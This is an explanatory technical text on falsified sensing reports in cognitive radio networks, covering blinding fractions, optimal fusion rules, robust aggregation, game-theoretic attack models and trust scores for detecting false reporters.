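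Kailkhura and colleagues prove more generally that, against a fixed majority rule and for shares of attackers somewhat below the limit, the worst attack is either inverting every report or always lying in one direction, depending on the sensors and the channel. If the centre knows the attackers' strategy and uses the best rule, inverting every report is the worst attack for any share up to one half. Attackers who don't know the rule can only try to make each report wrong as often as possible. With a detection probability of 0.8, a false-alarm probability of 0.1 and a channel that is busy 90% of the time, they do this by changing "busy" to "idle" and never the reverse. Testing a fixed voting rule only against inverters may therefore miss the most damaging attack.

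The centre doesn't need to know the exact share of attackers. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) show that a rule designed for an upper bound on the share performs at least as well when the true share is below the bound as when it equals the bound. They study large networks using Chernoff information, the rate at which the overall error falls as reports accumulate, and again find a limit of one half, with constant inversion as the best attack below it. By this measure, if one third of the reporters invert their reports, the centre needs about fourteen times as many reports.

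### Finer reports

The limit appears to rise when radios send more than one bit. Nadendla and colleagues let each radio report one of M signal levels and obtain a blinding fraction of (M − 1) / M. This fraction is 75% for two-bit reports, 87.5% for three bits and 99.6% for eight.

In their model, the best attack is to send a random level other than the one observed. If there are four levels and three quarters of the radios do this, the honest quarter sends the true level and each of the three false levels also comes from a quarter of the radios. All four levels then arrive equally often, whatever the true level is, so it cannot be inferred from the reports.

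This higher limit holds only if attackers don't know the thresholds between the levels and so treat the levels as unordered labels. In the four-level example, an attacker that knows only which end of the scale means a strong signal can reverse the scale. Its reports from a busy channel then look exactly like honest reports from an idle one, and half of the radios are enough to blind the centre. If the attackers know the truth, the limit is 37.5% whether the radios send all four levels or only one bit for "upper two" or "lower two".

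Finer reports are still worth having when the radios have the capacity to send them. In this example, an honest report carries 1.14 nats with four levels and 0.83 with two. However, Nadendla and colleagues find that coarse reports can work better for estimating a quantity when the sensors are very noisy and few of them are false. A designer who uses eight-bit reports and expects the group to withstand 99% false reporters is also relying on the attackers' ignorance.

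### Reports that pass through other radios

In a large network, distant radios may be out of the centre's range and have to send their reports through others, forming a tree with the centre at its root. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2014) assumes that a false reporter can alter every report it forwards as well as its own. The damage then depends on the share of reports that false reporters invert on the way to the centre. By capturing half of the radios that report directly to the centre, attackers can prevent it from learning anything from the reports.

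If four radios report directly to the centre and each forwards the reports of ten others, the network has 44 radios. Two inverters at the top are enough to blind it, although they are less than 5% of the total. Adding honest radios further down the tree doesn't help, because their reports pass through the same four. (The analysis allows at most one false reporter on each path, since a second inverter would undo the work of the first.)

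If each radio signs its own report, a relay can withhold the report but can't invert it without being noticed. The limit then depends again on the share of false reporters in the whole network, except that captured relays can also block reports from honest radios.

### What the limits take for granted

All these calculations assume that radios observe the channel independently. If the nine radios sit in three groups, each behind a hill, and all the radios in a group always sense the same thing, nine honest reports carry 5.3 nats instead of 15.8. Three false reporters could also do more harm in some positions than in others. But shared conditions also make some false reports detectable. Two radios on the same roof should measure similar signals, so if their reports regularly conflict, at least one radio is faulty or reporting falsely. Defences that compare reports with position and signal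 strength use these correlations as evidence instead of assuming independence.

The formulas also assume that each report has the same independent chance of coming from an inverter. This fits a crowd of phones that join and leave, but it overstates the damage in a group with fixed membership. If each of the nine radios had a one-third chance of being an inverter, five or more would be inverters 14% of the time, and a majority vote would fail in 20% of rounds. With exactly three inverters, it fails in 8.7% of rounds. When exactly one third of the radios are inverters, 57 radios are enough to match the accuracy of nine honest ones. That is about six times as many, compared with twelve times under the formulas' assumption. In both cases, the limit on the share of inverters is one half.

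The assumption of anonymity, that the centre has no reason to trust any radio more than another, matters more. The result fails if the centre knows that even one radio is honest, because it could follow that radio alone and be wrong in 10% of rounds, whatever the others sent. Trust scores relax this assumption by giving reporters different weights. They can do this because they also relax the assumption that the centre decides after a single round and remembers nothing.

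If five of ten radios are inverters, the group is exactly at the blinding fraction, and the reports from any one round carry no information. Over many rounds, two radios of the same kind agree 82% of the time and two of different kinds only 18%, so the centre can sort them into two camps, but it still cannot tell which camp is honest. If the channel is busy half the time, more reports will not help, because the two camps' reports are perfectly symmetric. If the centre knows that the channel is busy only 30% of the time, it can identify the honest camp, which reports "busy" in 34% of rounds, against 66% for the inverters. Kailkhura and colleagues likewise propose a scheme for tree networks that can identify false reporters even when the centre is blind.

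Once the camps are clear, verifying the true state of the channel in a single round identifies the honest camp with less than a 0.1% chance of error. The calculations treat the share β as fixed, but penalties and payments change it by giving radios a reason not to lie. Attackers can respond by changing their behaviour from round to round, and then the camps may never become clear.

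## Combining reports when some may be false

A new fusion centre has no record of which radios have been reliable, but it must still combine nine reports into one decision. The rule it uses determines how much harm one false reporter can do.

### Counting votes

The simplest rules declare the channel busy if at least k of the nine radios report "busy". The OR rule uses k = 1, so one such report is enough. A majority vote uses k = 5, and the AND rule uses k = 9, so all nine radios must report "busy". The table compares these three rules, and two others with values of k in between, when all nine radios are honest and when one of them always reports "busy".

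| "Busy" reports required | All honest: idle rounds wrongly closed | All honest: busy rounds missed | One always "busy": idle rounds wrongly closed | One always "busy": busy rounds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 61% | Under 0.01% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 5.3% | Under 0.01% | 19% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 (majority) | 0.09% | 0.09% | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| 7 | Under 0.01% | 5.3% | Under 0.01% | 3.8% |
| 9 (AND) | Under 0.01% | 61% | Under 0.01% | 57% |

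Under OR, the false radio makes the combined decision permanently "busy". Under AND it has almost no influence, because the decision depends on the other eight radios. A radio that always reports "idle" does not affect the result under OR, but under AND it makes the decision permanently "idle". A majority vote limits the damage, with either kind of false radio raising the overall error from 0.09% to 0.27%.

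For a centre that knows the false reporters' habits but not their identities, Kailkhura and colleagues give a formula for the best threshold. Let π₁ and π₀ be the chances that a report says "busy" when the channel is busy and when it is idle, averaged over honest and false radios, and let q be the share of rounds in which the channel is busy. As long as π₁ is larger than π₀, the centre should declare the channel busy when the number of "busy" reports exceeds

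K = ln[((1 − q) / q) · ((1 − π₀) / (1 − π₁))ⁿ] / ln[π₁(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π₁))]

If a third of the nine radios always say "busy", π₁ is 0.93, π₀ is 0.40 and K is 6.5, so the centre should require seven "busy" reports. With exactly three such radios, requiring seven lowers the error from 5.7% to 0.86%. But if all nine radios are honest, it raises the error from 0.09% to 2.6%. If the three false radios always say "idle" instead, the count of "busy" reports can never reach seven, so the centre misses the owner in every busy round.

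### Weighting each report

Counting reports treats all reporters alike. In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) worked out the best way to combine reports from detectors of differing quality. Their rule follows from Bayes' theorem in three steps.

1. The centre should declare "busy" if the reports it received make "busy" more probable than "idle". This happens when the reports' probability under "busy", divided by their probability under "idle", exceeds (1 − q) / q.
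2. If the radios err independently, that ratio is the product of one ratio for each report.
3. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each report adds a weight to a running total.

A "busy" report from radio i adds ln(P_d,i / P_f,i), and an "idle" report adds ln((1 − P_d,i) / (1 − P_f,i)), which is normally negative. The centre declares the channel busy if the total exceeds ln((1 − q) / q). With nine equally good radios and a channel that is busy half the time, each report adds or subtracts 2.20 and the threshold is zero, so the rule is a majority vote. If interfering with the owner is a hundred times as bad as wasting an idle round, the threshold falls by ln 100, or 4.6, and "busy" reports from four of the nine radios are enough.

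Suppose now that a radio reports the opposite of what it observes with probability p. It then reports "busy" with probability 0.9 − 0.8p when the channel is busy and 0.1 + 0.8p when the channel is idle.

| Chance of inverting, p | Chance that a report is correct | Weight of a "busy" report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 1 | 10% | −2.20 |

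A negative weight turns a "busy" report into evidence for "idle", so the rule automatically flips the reports of a known inverter. It also handles lies in one direction. When the exploiter changes half of its "idle" observations to "busy", its "busy" reports get a weight of only 0.55, but its "idle" reports keep the full −2.20.

Suppose three of the nine radios invert their reports a quarter of the time and the centre knows which three. The error is 0.86% if the centre discards their reports, 0.67% if it counts all nine radios equally, and 0.44% if it gives the three their correct, lower weight. The lower weight also limits the damage if the centre has misjudged them. If the three start inverting every report while the centre still gives them a weight of 0.85, the error is 1.5%, compared with 8.7% under a plain majority vote.

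The rule requires every radio's detection and false-alarm probabilities, but *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* points out that these are often unavailable in practice. It estimates them by comparing each detector with the combined decision of the others, so the centre must first build up a record.

The rule also assumes that the radios err independently. If five of the nine honest radios sit behind the same hill and always sense the same thing, equal weights let those five decide every round, and the error is 10%. Treating them as a single radio reduces the error to 0.86%. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to such cases, but the centre must then also know the correlations among the radios. False reporters that coordinate create further correlations, which a new centre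 cannot know.

### Averaging numerical readings

Radios can also report the signal strength they measured, and one common way to combine these readings is to add them up. But a single false reading can outweigh all the honest reports. Wagner (2004), in *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks*, illustrates this with a building whose air conditioning responds to the average temperature of its rooms. An occupant can make the system cool the building by holding a cigarette lighter under one sensor.

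An attacker can raise the average of n readings by δ by adding nδ to one of them. If nine radios measure 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median (the middle value) are 3. Changing one 3 to 93 moves the mean to 13 but leaves the median at 3. The median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as no more than four of the nine are false, but five false readings can move it anywhere.

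Wagner compares such methods by their breakdown point, the share of bad values that can move the result without limit. The table's last column gives the typical error when no reading has been falsified and the noise is normally distributed.

| Method | Breakdown point | Error relative to the mean, all honest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping the top and bottom 5% | 5% | Slightly above 1 |
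| Median of the averages of all pairs (Hodges-Lehmann) | 29% | Within about 5% |
| Median | 50% | 1.25 |

An honest group that uses the median needs about 57% more sensors to match the accuracy of the mean. Trimming requires fewer extra sensors but tolerates fewer false readings. With nine radios, 5% is less than one reading, so the centre would have to drop at least one from each end. Wagner finds that the 5% trimmed mean is more accurate than the median only with roughly a hundred sensors or more.

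Below the breakdown point, attackers can still shift the result by a limited amount. In Wagner's formula, k false readings multiply the median's typical error by √(1 + 0.101k²), regardless of the number of sensors, n. This understates how much a large group limits the damage, because the derivation places the quantiles of the readings too close to the centre by a factor of √n. The corrected multiplier is about √(1 + 4k²/n). An attacker who can choose which ten readings to change therefore slightly more than doubles the error among 100 sensors but raises it by only 2% among 10,000.

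Another defence is for the centre to clip every reading to lie between l and u, so that k false readings can move the mean by at most k(u − l)/n. Narrowing the range lowers this limit but discards more information. One-bit voting is the extreme case, in which each radio can change the count by at most one.

All these methods discount unusual readings, which is a mistake when only one sensor is well placed to detect the event. Wagner's example is a fire alarm that must sound as soon as any sensor detects smoke. It needs something like the OR rule, although one false report can then set it off. The same problem arises if eight radios sit behind a hill and only the ninth can pick up the owner's signal.

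### Deciding several rounds together

A centre that has no record can build one by collecting reports for several rounds before it decides. In *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015), the centre then decides all the rounds at once. The collected reports help it identify which radios send false reports, and it uses that knowledge to correct its decisions.

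Suppose that three of the nine radios are inverters and the channel is busy. All three inverters sense it correctly and say "idle". Two of the six honest radios mistakenly say "idle" too, so the majority vote is wrong by five to four. But the same three radios contradicted the rest in most other rounds, so the centre flips their reports. The count becomes seven to two for "busy", and the odds in favour of "busy" are 9⁵, or about 59,000 to one.

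The method does this without ever classifying a radio outright. It considers every possible sequence of channel states over T rounds, such as "busy, idle, idle, busy". For each sequence, it counts the rounds mᵢ in which radio i's report matches. If each radio is false with probability β, independently of the others, the likelihood of the sequence is the product over all radios of

(1 − β) · (1 − ε)^mᵢ · ε^(T − mᵢ) + β · (1 − δ)^mᵢ · δ^(T − mᵢ)

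Here ε is the chance that an honest radio's report is wrong, and δ = ε(1 − p) + (1 − ε)p is the chance that a false radio's report is wrong if it inverts with probability p. The first term is the probability of the radio's record if it is honest, and the second is the probability if it is false. If false radios always invert, a record that matches the sequence in one round in ten is far more probable if the radio is false, so its reports count in reverse. The centre chooses the sequence with the highest likelihood. If it knows exactly how many radios are false, it instead adds up the likelihoods over all possible groups of that many false radios.

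When there are no false reporters and the centre knows it, the rule reduces to a majority vote, so an honest group loses no accuracy. But the rule adds delay and computation. Ten rounds have 1,024 possible sequences, and thirty have more than a billion. The rounds can be different channels that the radios sense at the same time, which removes most of the delay. Kallas also developed an approximate method that can handle thirty rounds.

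### A game between the centre and the false reporters

The formula requires p, which the false reporters choose. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) treats this choice as a game. The false reporters choose p to maximize the error rate, and the centre tries to minimize it by choosing which value of p to use in the formula. Neither knows the other's choice.

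Inverting every report does the most damage only while the centre can't tell which radios are doing it, because once it can, it can flip their reports back. If a radio instead inverts half its reports at random, they carry no information, even after the centre has identified the radio. False reporters therefore have to choose between pushing the centre towards the wrong answer and depriving it of information.

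Abrardo and colleagues simulated 20 radios, each wrong 10% of the time when honest. False radios inverted their reports with probability p, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. In one case the centre was told that exactly six radios were false, and it decided four rounds together. If the six always inverted their reports and the centre assumed so, its error rate was about 5 in a million, close to the 3.4 in a million that Kallas reports for a group with no false radios. If they reported at random (p = 0.5) and the centre assumed that, the error rate was 380 in a million. Random reports caused more errors than always inverting, whatever the centre assumed.

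With nine false radios and four rounds, the centre had more trouble identifying them, and constant inversion was the best attack, causing an error of 5.5%. With eight, neither side had a single best choice. At equilibrium the false reporters inverted every report with probability 0.82 and sent coin flips with probability 0.18, while the centre assumed a p of 0.8 or 0.9. The resulting error was about 0.36%. (One table in the paper prints a figure ten times smaller, which is inconsistent with the other results.)

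More rounds made inversion riskier for the attackers. When the centre decided on ten rounds at once, the attackers used coin flips 92% of the time with eight false radios and half the time with nine. The next table compares the error rates for ten rounds with those of a majority vote and of the better of two earlier methods that exclude suspicious radios. Each method is tested against the attack that works best against it.

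| What the centre knows about the 20 radios | Majority vote | Excluding suspects | Joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 are false | 1.6% | 0.014% | 0.012% |
| Exactly 8 are false | 12.6% | 0.097% | 0.041% |
| Exactly 9 are false | 27.9% | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| Fewer than 10 are false | 15.4% | 1.4% | 0.068% |
| Each is false with probability 0.3 | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Each is false with probability 0.4 | 23.9% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
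| Each is false with probability 0.45 | 36.3% | 33.3% | 33.1% |

Joint decision does best in every row, but its advantage nearly disappears in the last three. When each radio has a 0.45 probability of being false, an average of nine are false, yet the error is about 200 times as high as with exactly nine. The difference comes from cases in which at least half of the radios are false. The chance that more than half of the 20 are false, plus half the chance of a tie, is 3.3%, 18.6% and 32.9% for the three probabilities, which accounts for almost all of the error. The centre can sort the radios into two groups but sometimes believes the wrong one. A guarantee that fewer than half are false would therefore help it more than several extra rounds.

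These results apply to false reporters that act independently and keep the same p throughout. The game doesn't cover attackers that coordinate their reports or lie only in certain rounds.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Misjudging p can greatly increase the centre's error, even when it knows how many radios are false. Suppose nine of 20 radios are false and send coin flips for ten rounds. The centre's error is 0.067% if it assumes coin flips, but 1.7% if it assumes constant inversion, because it then treats random reports as reversed evidence. If the false radios always invert, wrongly assuming coin flips raises the error from 0.024% to 0.70%. At equilibrium the centre assumes an intermediate p of 0.7 or 0.8.

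Overestimating the number of false radios can do as much damage as ignoring them. Suppose all nine radios in the running example are honest, but the centre is certain that exactly three are inverters. Over many rounds, the joint rule will settle on three honest radios as the inverters and flip their reports. The error is then 8.7%, the same as when a majority vote includes three real inverters.

The centre can detect this kind of mistake from the votes before it learns the true state of the channel in any round. Nine honest radios split five to four in only 0.8% of rounds, while a group with three inverters does so in 36%. Over 50 rounds, the centre should expect none or one of these narrow splits if all the radios are honest, and about 18 if three are inverters. Three radios that always report "busy" produce a different pattern, because the number of "busy" reports never falls below three.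 But if the channel is busy half the time, six inverters produce the same pattern of splits as three, so the centre can't rule out a false majority from the counts.

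## Scoring reporters on their record

A fusion centre that decides ten rounds together learns something about each radio and then throws it away. If the network runs for months, the centre can instead keep a trust score for each radio, a number that it updates after every round and uses to weight the radio's next report. To build such a score, the centre has to choose

1. a reference to compare each report with, usually the group's own decision, because nobody tells the centre the truth
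2. a way of counting agreements and disagreements
3. a rule that turns the counts into a weight
4. a point at which to exclude a radio, and a condition for readmitting it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a very simple version. The centre compares reports with the group's decision for T rounds, then excludes every radio that disagreed more than η times and counts the others equally. If a radio disagrees with probability P in each round, its chance of exclusion is

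Σ C(T, j) · Pʲ · (1 − P)ᵀ⁻ʲ, summed from j = η + 1 to T

If three of the nine radios always invert their reports, an honest radio disagrees with the majority in 12% of rounds and an inverter in 82%. If the centre excludes any radio that disagrees more than four times in ten rounds, it has a 0.4% chance of excluding a given honest radio and the same chance of missing a given inverter.

### How many rounds it takes

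Radios that lie only occasionally take much longer to identify. Suppose for now that the centre learns the true state of the channel after each round. An honest radio is wrong in 10% of rounds, and a radio that inverts a tenth of its reports is wrong in 18%. To tell them apart with a 5% chance of error each way, the centre needs about

T = [1.645 · (√(P_H(1 − P_H)) + √(P_B(1 − P_B))) / (P_B − P_H)]²

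rounds, where P_H and P_B are the two error rates and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5% of a normal distribution. The result is 198. Over 200 rounds, the honest radio makes about 20 errors, give or take 4, and the other about 36, give or take 5. The centre should draw the line at 27.

| Share of reports inverted | Reports that are wrong | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 3 |
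| 50% | 50% | 13 |
| 25% | 30% | About 40 |
| 10% | 18% | About 200 |
| 5% | 14% | About 700 |
| 1% | 10.8% | About 16,000 |

The centre can save time with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Enhanced Robust Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio* (Zhu and Seo, 2009) gives the textbook formula for the test's average length. Here, that average is 106 rounds for an honest radio and 90 for one that inverts a tenth of its reports, about half the number a fixed-length test needs.

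Slow detection matters less than the table suggests, because a radio that rarely sends false reports does little damage. Three radios that each invert a tenth of their reports raise the group's error from 0.09% to only 0.24%. Excluding honest radios is a bigger concern. With a 5% error rate, the centre has a 37% chance of excluding at least one of nine honest radios, and if it repeats the test every 200 rounds, it will eventually exclude them all. Reducing both error rates to 0.1% takes about 700 rounds.

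### The weighted sequential test

*Enhancing Attack Resilience in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Chen, 2008) presents one of the earliest trust scores for spectrum sensing, which Chen developed with Jung-Min Park and Kaigui Bian. The method adds scores to a sequential test of whether the channel is busy. The centre polls one radio at a time and multiplies the reports' likelihood ratios, the same "busy"-to-"idle" ratios that Chair and Varshney's rule combines. It declares the channel busy if the product rises above an upper threshold and idle if it falls below a lower one. Otherwise it polls another radio.

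In the nine-radio example, a "busy" report multiplies the product by 9 and an "idle" report divides it by 9. If the centre tolerates a 0.1% chance of error each way, the thresholds are 999 and 1/999, so four matching reports in a row are enough for a decision. This saves time when the reporters are honest, but it also means a few false reports can decide the result.

The weighted version keeps a score r for each radio and works as follows:

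- Every score starts at 0.
- After each decision, the centre adds 1 to the score of every polled radio that agreed with the decision and subtracts 1 from the score of every polled radio that disagreed.
- A radio's weight is 0 if r ≤ −g, and (r + g) / (r_max + g) otherwise, where r_max is the highest score in the group and g is 5.
- In the next test, the centre raises each report's likelihood ratio to the power of the radio's weight before multiplying. A weight of 1 leaves the report at full strength, and a weight of 0 turns its ratio into 1, which changes nothing.

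Suppose the group's decisions are nearly always right. After 100 rounds, an honest radio has a score of about 80, and one that always inverts its reports has a score of about −80. If 80 is the highest score, their weights are 1 and 0. A radio that inverts a tenth of its reports has a score of about 64 and a weight of 0.81, while one that reports at random has a score near 0 and a weight of 0.06. The constant g protects honest radios from early bad luck. Without it, a radio that disagreed with the group in the first round would lose all its weight, and any false reporters that had agreed would gain influence.

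The rule has no separate procedure for excluding or readmitting radios. The centre keeps polling a radio whose weight is zero, and the radio regains influence once its score climbs above −5. From −80, that takes 76 consecutive agreements. The weight also never becomes negative, so the centre ignores a radio that always reports the opposite of what it senses, even though flipping those reports would make them useful.

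Chen tested the method in a simulation of 500 moving radios in a square two kilometres wide, with a television tower three kilometres from its centre. Each radio acted as a fusion centre for its neighbours, and together they made 120,000 decisions over two simulated hours. When 100 of the radios inverted every report, the weighted test was still right 96.8% of the time. These attackers reduced the accuracy of the unweighted sequential test most. A plain majority vote also did very well against them, but it was the least robust method when the attackers always reported "idle".

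The weighted test needed 4.5 to 5.5 times as many samples as the unweighted test, and this ratio grew with the number of attackers. Zhu and Seo give the ratio as four to five, with sensing time increasing correspondingly. They attribute much of the increase to the weights. Only the radio with the highest score has a weight of 1, and every lower weight slows the test. In the nine-radio example, a report with a weight of one half multiplies the product by only 3, so the centre needs seven matching reports instead of four. If all the evidence is weak, the product may stay between the thresholds and the test may never end.

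Zhu and Seo therefore divide by the average score instead of the highest, poll the radios with the best scores first, and declare the channel busy if the test is still undecided after 100 reports. They also let radios mark reports as strong or weak, and give weak ones half weight. In their simulations of 100 radios, these changes cut the number of samples by 40% to 50% with similar error rates. A second variant drops the likelihood ratios and adds up weighted votes until one side leads by 15, which cut the number of samples by about 75%. Scoring then needs about as many samples as the unweighted test, so most of the extra samples in the original version came from details of its design.

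### The beta reputation score

A score of 64 in Chen's scheme could come from 64 agreements in a row or from 532 agreements and 468 disagreements. The beta reputation score distinguishes these cases by estimating how often the radio agrees:

score = (agreements + 1) / (all comparisons + 2)

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. If every agreement rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after *a* agreements and *b* disagreements a radio's agreement rate has a beta distribution with parameters *a* + 1 and *b* + 1, and the score is its mean. A new radio scores 0.5, one with nine agreements in ten rounds scores 0.83, and one with 90 in 100 scores 0.89. The standard deviation of the distribution measures the uncertainty in the score, and it is 0.10 after the ten rounds and 0.03 after the hundred.

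Jøsang and Ismail proposed the score in 2002 for online trading, where buyers rate sellers. In *Reputation-based framework for high integrity sensor networks* (2004), Ganeriwal and Srivastava applied it to sensor networks, where each sensor keeps such a record of its neighbours. The 2008 journal version by Ganeriwal, Balzano and Srivastava discusses wider uses, such as by organizations that test whether companies obey environmental laws and must be able to trust their sensors.

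The score fits well with Chair and Varshney's rule for weighting reports. If agreement with the reference is a fair measure of accuracy, the right weight is the logarithm of the odds that a report is correct, which works out as

weight = ln((a + 1) / (b + 1))

A radio with 90 agreements in 100 rounds gets a weight of 2.11, close to the 2.20 it would get if the centre knew its accuracy exactly. A radio with nine agreements in ten rounds gets only 1.61, because the shorter record is weaker evidence. A radio with no record gets 0, and one that always inverts its reports gets a negative weight.

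A long good record makes the plain formula slow to react. A radio that has been honest for 1,000 rounds has about 900 agreements and 100 disagreements. If an intruder then takes it over and inverts every report, its score stays above 0.5 for another 1,000 rounds. Ganeriwal and Srivastava let old evidence fade for this reason. Before each update, the centre multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1:

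- a ← λa + 1 and b ← λb after an agreement
- a ← λa and b ← λb + 1 after a disagreement

With λ = 0.98, the sum of the two counts never exceeds 1 / (1 − λ), or 50, and the radio's score falls below 0.5 after about 34 rounds instead of 1,000.

Forgetting makes the score noisier, though. With λ = 0.98, it fluctuates as much as an average over the last 99 rounds, which is too few for the centre to pick out a radio that inverts a tenth of its reports. That takes 200 rounds. Setting λ to 0.99 gives the equivalent of 199 rounds, but then the captured radio keeps a score above 0.5 for 69 rounds. A designer has to choose between detecting sudden changes and detecting a low, steady rate of false reports, or keep two scores with different values of λ.

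The forgetting factor also lets an excluded radio return. If the centre stops comparing the radio's reports but keeps shrinking its counts, its score drifts towards 0.5 and it eventually gets another trial. This helps lying radios as well as repaired ones, which is one reason why a radio can benefit from timing its lies to protect its score.

### Allowing for noisy links

Some disagreements arise because noise on the links between radios flips bits in an honest report. Bhattacharjee, Debroy and colleagues (2011), in *Trust based Fusion over Noisy Channels through Anomaly Detection*, study this problem in a network without a fusion centre, where each radio listens to many channels, broadcasts one bit for each, and scores its neighbours.

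The reference is the receiving radio's own prediction of what its neighbour should have observed. The radio estimates the neighbour's distance, but not its direction, from the strength of the neighbour's broadcast. It also has the location of the owner's transmitter, so it can calculate the strongest and weakest signal the neighbour could be receiving from that transmitter. Suppose the transmitter is 1 km away, the neighbour is 100 m away, and signal power falls with the cube of distance. The transmitter's signal should then be at most 1.4 decibels stronger or 1.2 decibels weaker at the neighbour than at the radio. The radio predicts "busy" if both limits are above the detection threshold and "idle" if both are below it. If the threshold falls between them, the radio leaves the channel undecided.

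After comparing all the channels, the radio has m matches, d mismatches and u undecided channels. It divides the undecided ones in the same proportion as the others and adds a correction c for noise:

trust = [m + u · m / (m + d) + c] / (m + d + u)

The first two terms simplify to m / (m + d), the share of matches. The correction c is the number of mismatches expected from an honest neighbour. In the simulations, an honest radio had a false-alarm probability of 0.03 and missed a busy channel with probability 0.002, and the link flipped 1% of bits. An idle channel therefore arrived as "busy" with probability 0.03 × 0.99 + 0.97 × 0.01, or 3.9%, and a busy one as "idle" with probability 1.2%. For 50 channels, half of them busy, c is 1.3 and raises the score by 0.026. False reporters get nearly the same increase, so the correction doesn't help distinguish them from honest ones. It only makes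 an honest radio less likely to fall below a fixed threshold because of a bad link.

To smooth out temporary interference, the radio averages its counts over several time slots and then updates the score as 0.8 times the old value plus 0.2 times the new one. The effect of a low value halves after about three updates. The radio ignores any neighbour whose score is below 0.52. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose this threshold by trying values from 0.2 to 0.8 in their simulated network, so other networks may need a different one.

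The simulation had 30 radios, nine of them false, and measured how often a radio's conclusions differed from those it would have reached with honest neighbours. When the false radios inverted 80% of their bits, at least 90% of the radios were wrong on fewer than 8 of the 50 channels on average. When the false radios inverted less than about 40% of their bits, ignoring them did slightly more harm than good, because most of their bits were still true. An exclusion threshold should therefore not be too strict.

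Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried keeping every neighbour and weighting its vote by its trust score. This did worse than exclusion because several false reporters together could outvote the honest ones. The choice of weight probably explains much of this result. A neighbour with a score of 0.5 counted more than half as much as one with 0.9, while the logarithmic rule would have given it a weight of zero.

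No threshold helped the radios with mostly false neighbours. One radio had two neighbours, both false, and another had three, two of them false. These two radios made more than half of the 125 errors that remained across the network when the false radios inverted half their bits. Both would have done better to rely on their own receivers.

### When the group is its own reference

Most schemes use the group's decision as the reference, as Chen's does. False reporters who sway the decision then lower the scores of honest radios and raise their own. In the nine-radio example, with an unweighted majority vote, the agreement rates are as follows:

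| Inverters among the nine | Honest radio agrees with the group | Inverter agrees with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | – |
| 2 | 90% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 18% |
| 4 | 76% | 38% |
| 5 | 38% | 76% |

With up to four inverters, the honest radios still get the better scores. If the centre uses the scores as weights, its decisions improve, which in turn makes the scores more accurate. With five, the inverters get the better scores and therefore more weight, which makes the decisions and the scores worse until the centre trusts the inverters almost completely.

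Chen proves that more accurate radios earn higher scores on average if the final decision is right more than half the time. A formula in Zhu and Seo's model shows why. If the decision is right with probability D and a radio's report is independently right with probability A, the radio's score changes by an average of (2D − 1)(2A − 1) per round. When D is below one half, the first factor is negative, so the most accurate radios lose points fastest.

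One remedy is to give narrow votes less influence on the scores. Biswas, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigation of the Spectrum Sensing Data Falsifying Attack in Cognitive Radio Networks*, multiply a radio's score by e^(ηρ) when it agrees with the decision and by e^(−ηρ) when it disagrees. Here η is a learning rate, and ρ is the winning margin divided by the number of votes. A unanimous vote of nine has ρ = 1, and a vote of five to four has ρ = 1/9. To discard old evidence, the centre divides out each round's factor after a set number of rounds.

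Leaving narrow votes out of the score updates helps when most of the radios are honest. With three inverters among the nine radios, votes of five to four are wrong 21% of the time, but wider votes are wrong only 1.8% of the time. If the centre updates its scores only after wider votes, it still uses 64% of the rounds. With five inverters, however, wider votes are wrong 80% of the time, compared with 67% for narrow ones, so leaving out the narrow votes strengthens a false majority.

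Biswas and colleagues simulated ten honest radios with error rates of up to 30% and ten false ones that were wrong at least 80% of the time. A majority vote was wrong in 40% of rounds, and their method in 0.6%. However, the majority was already right in most rounds, so the scores usually reinforced the correct side. A simpler score, a moving average that ignored the margin, had an error of only 0.02%. The case for counting margins therefore rests on radios that change their behaviour rather than on consistently false ones like these.

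A trusted sensor removes the circularity altogether. Zhang and colleagues mention schemes that judge radios against a few users known to be reliable. The sensor need not be perfect. If it is wrong in 10% of rounds, like any other radio, an honest radio disagrees with it 18% of the time and a constant inverter 82%, so the centre can tell them apart in five rounds instead of three. A radio that inverts a tenth of its reports disagrees with it 24% of the time and takes about 440 rounds to identify instead of 200. These times do not depend on how many of the other radios are false. Evidence from outside the group, such as whether a later transmission succeeded, can serve the same purpose.

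### Honest radios in poor locations

The group's decision can also mislead the centre when every radio reports honestly. Suppose the owner's signal never reaches five of the nine radios, so they report "busy" 10% of the time whatever the owner does. The other four detect the owner well. The majority misses the owner in 71% of busy rounds, and the radios that detected the signal lose points. If the channel is busy half the time, the four agree with the group in 64% of all rounds and the other five agree in 83%, so the centre would learn to ignore the only radios that can detect the owner.

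In *Quantifying Trust for Robust Fusion while Spectrum Sharing in Distributed DSA Networks*, Bhattacharjee, Debroy and Chatterjee object to majority references in general because two honest radios can report different things when one is inside the owner's coverage and the other is not. They keep the reference based on predicted signal strength, and for networks where mistakes must be avoided they add a more cautious score that counts undecided channels as uncertainty.

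Distance makes the problem worse. Chen points out that a cell in an 802.22 network can have a radius of 15 to 100 kilometres, so a radio that contradicts all the others may be the only one in range of the owner's transmitter. He suggests that the base station account for each radio's location when scoring it, so that a radio close to the transmitter loses more points for missing the signal and one out of range loses none. The base station then needs locations it can trust, since a false reporter could claim to be out of range.

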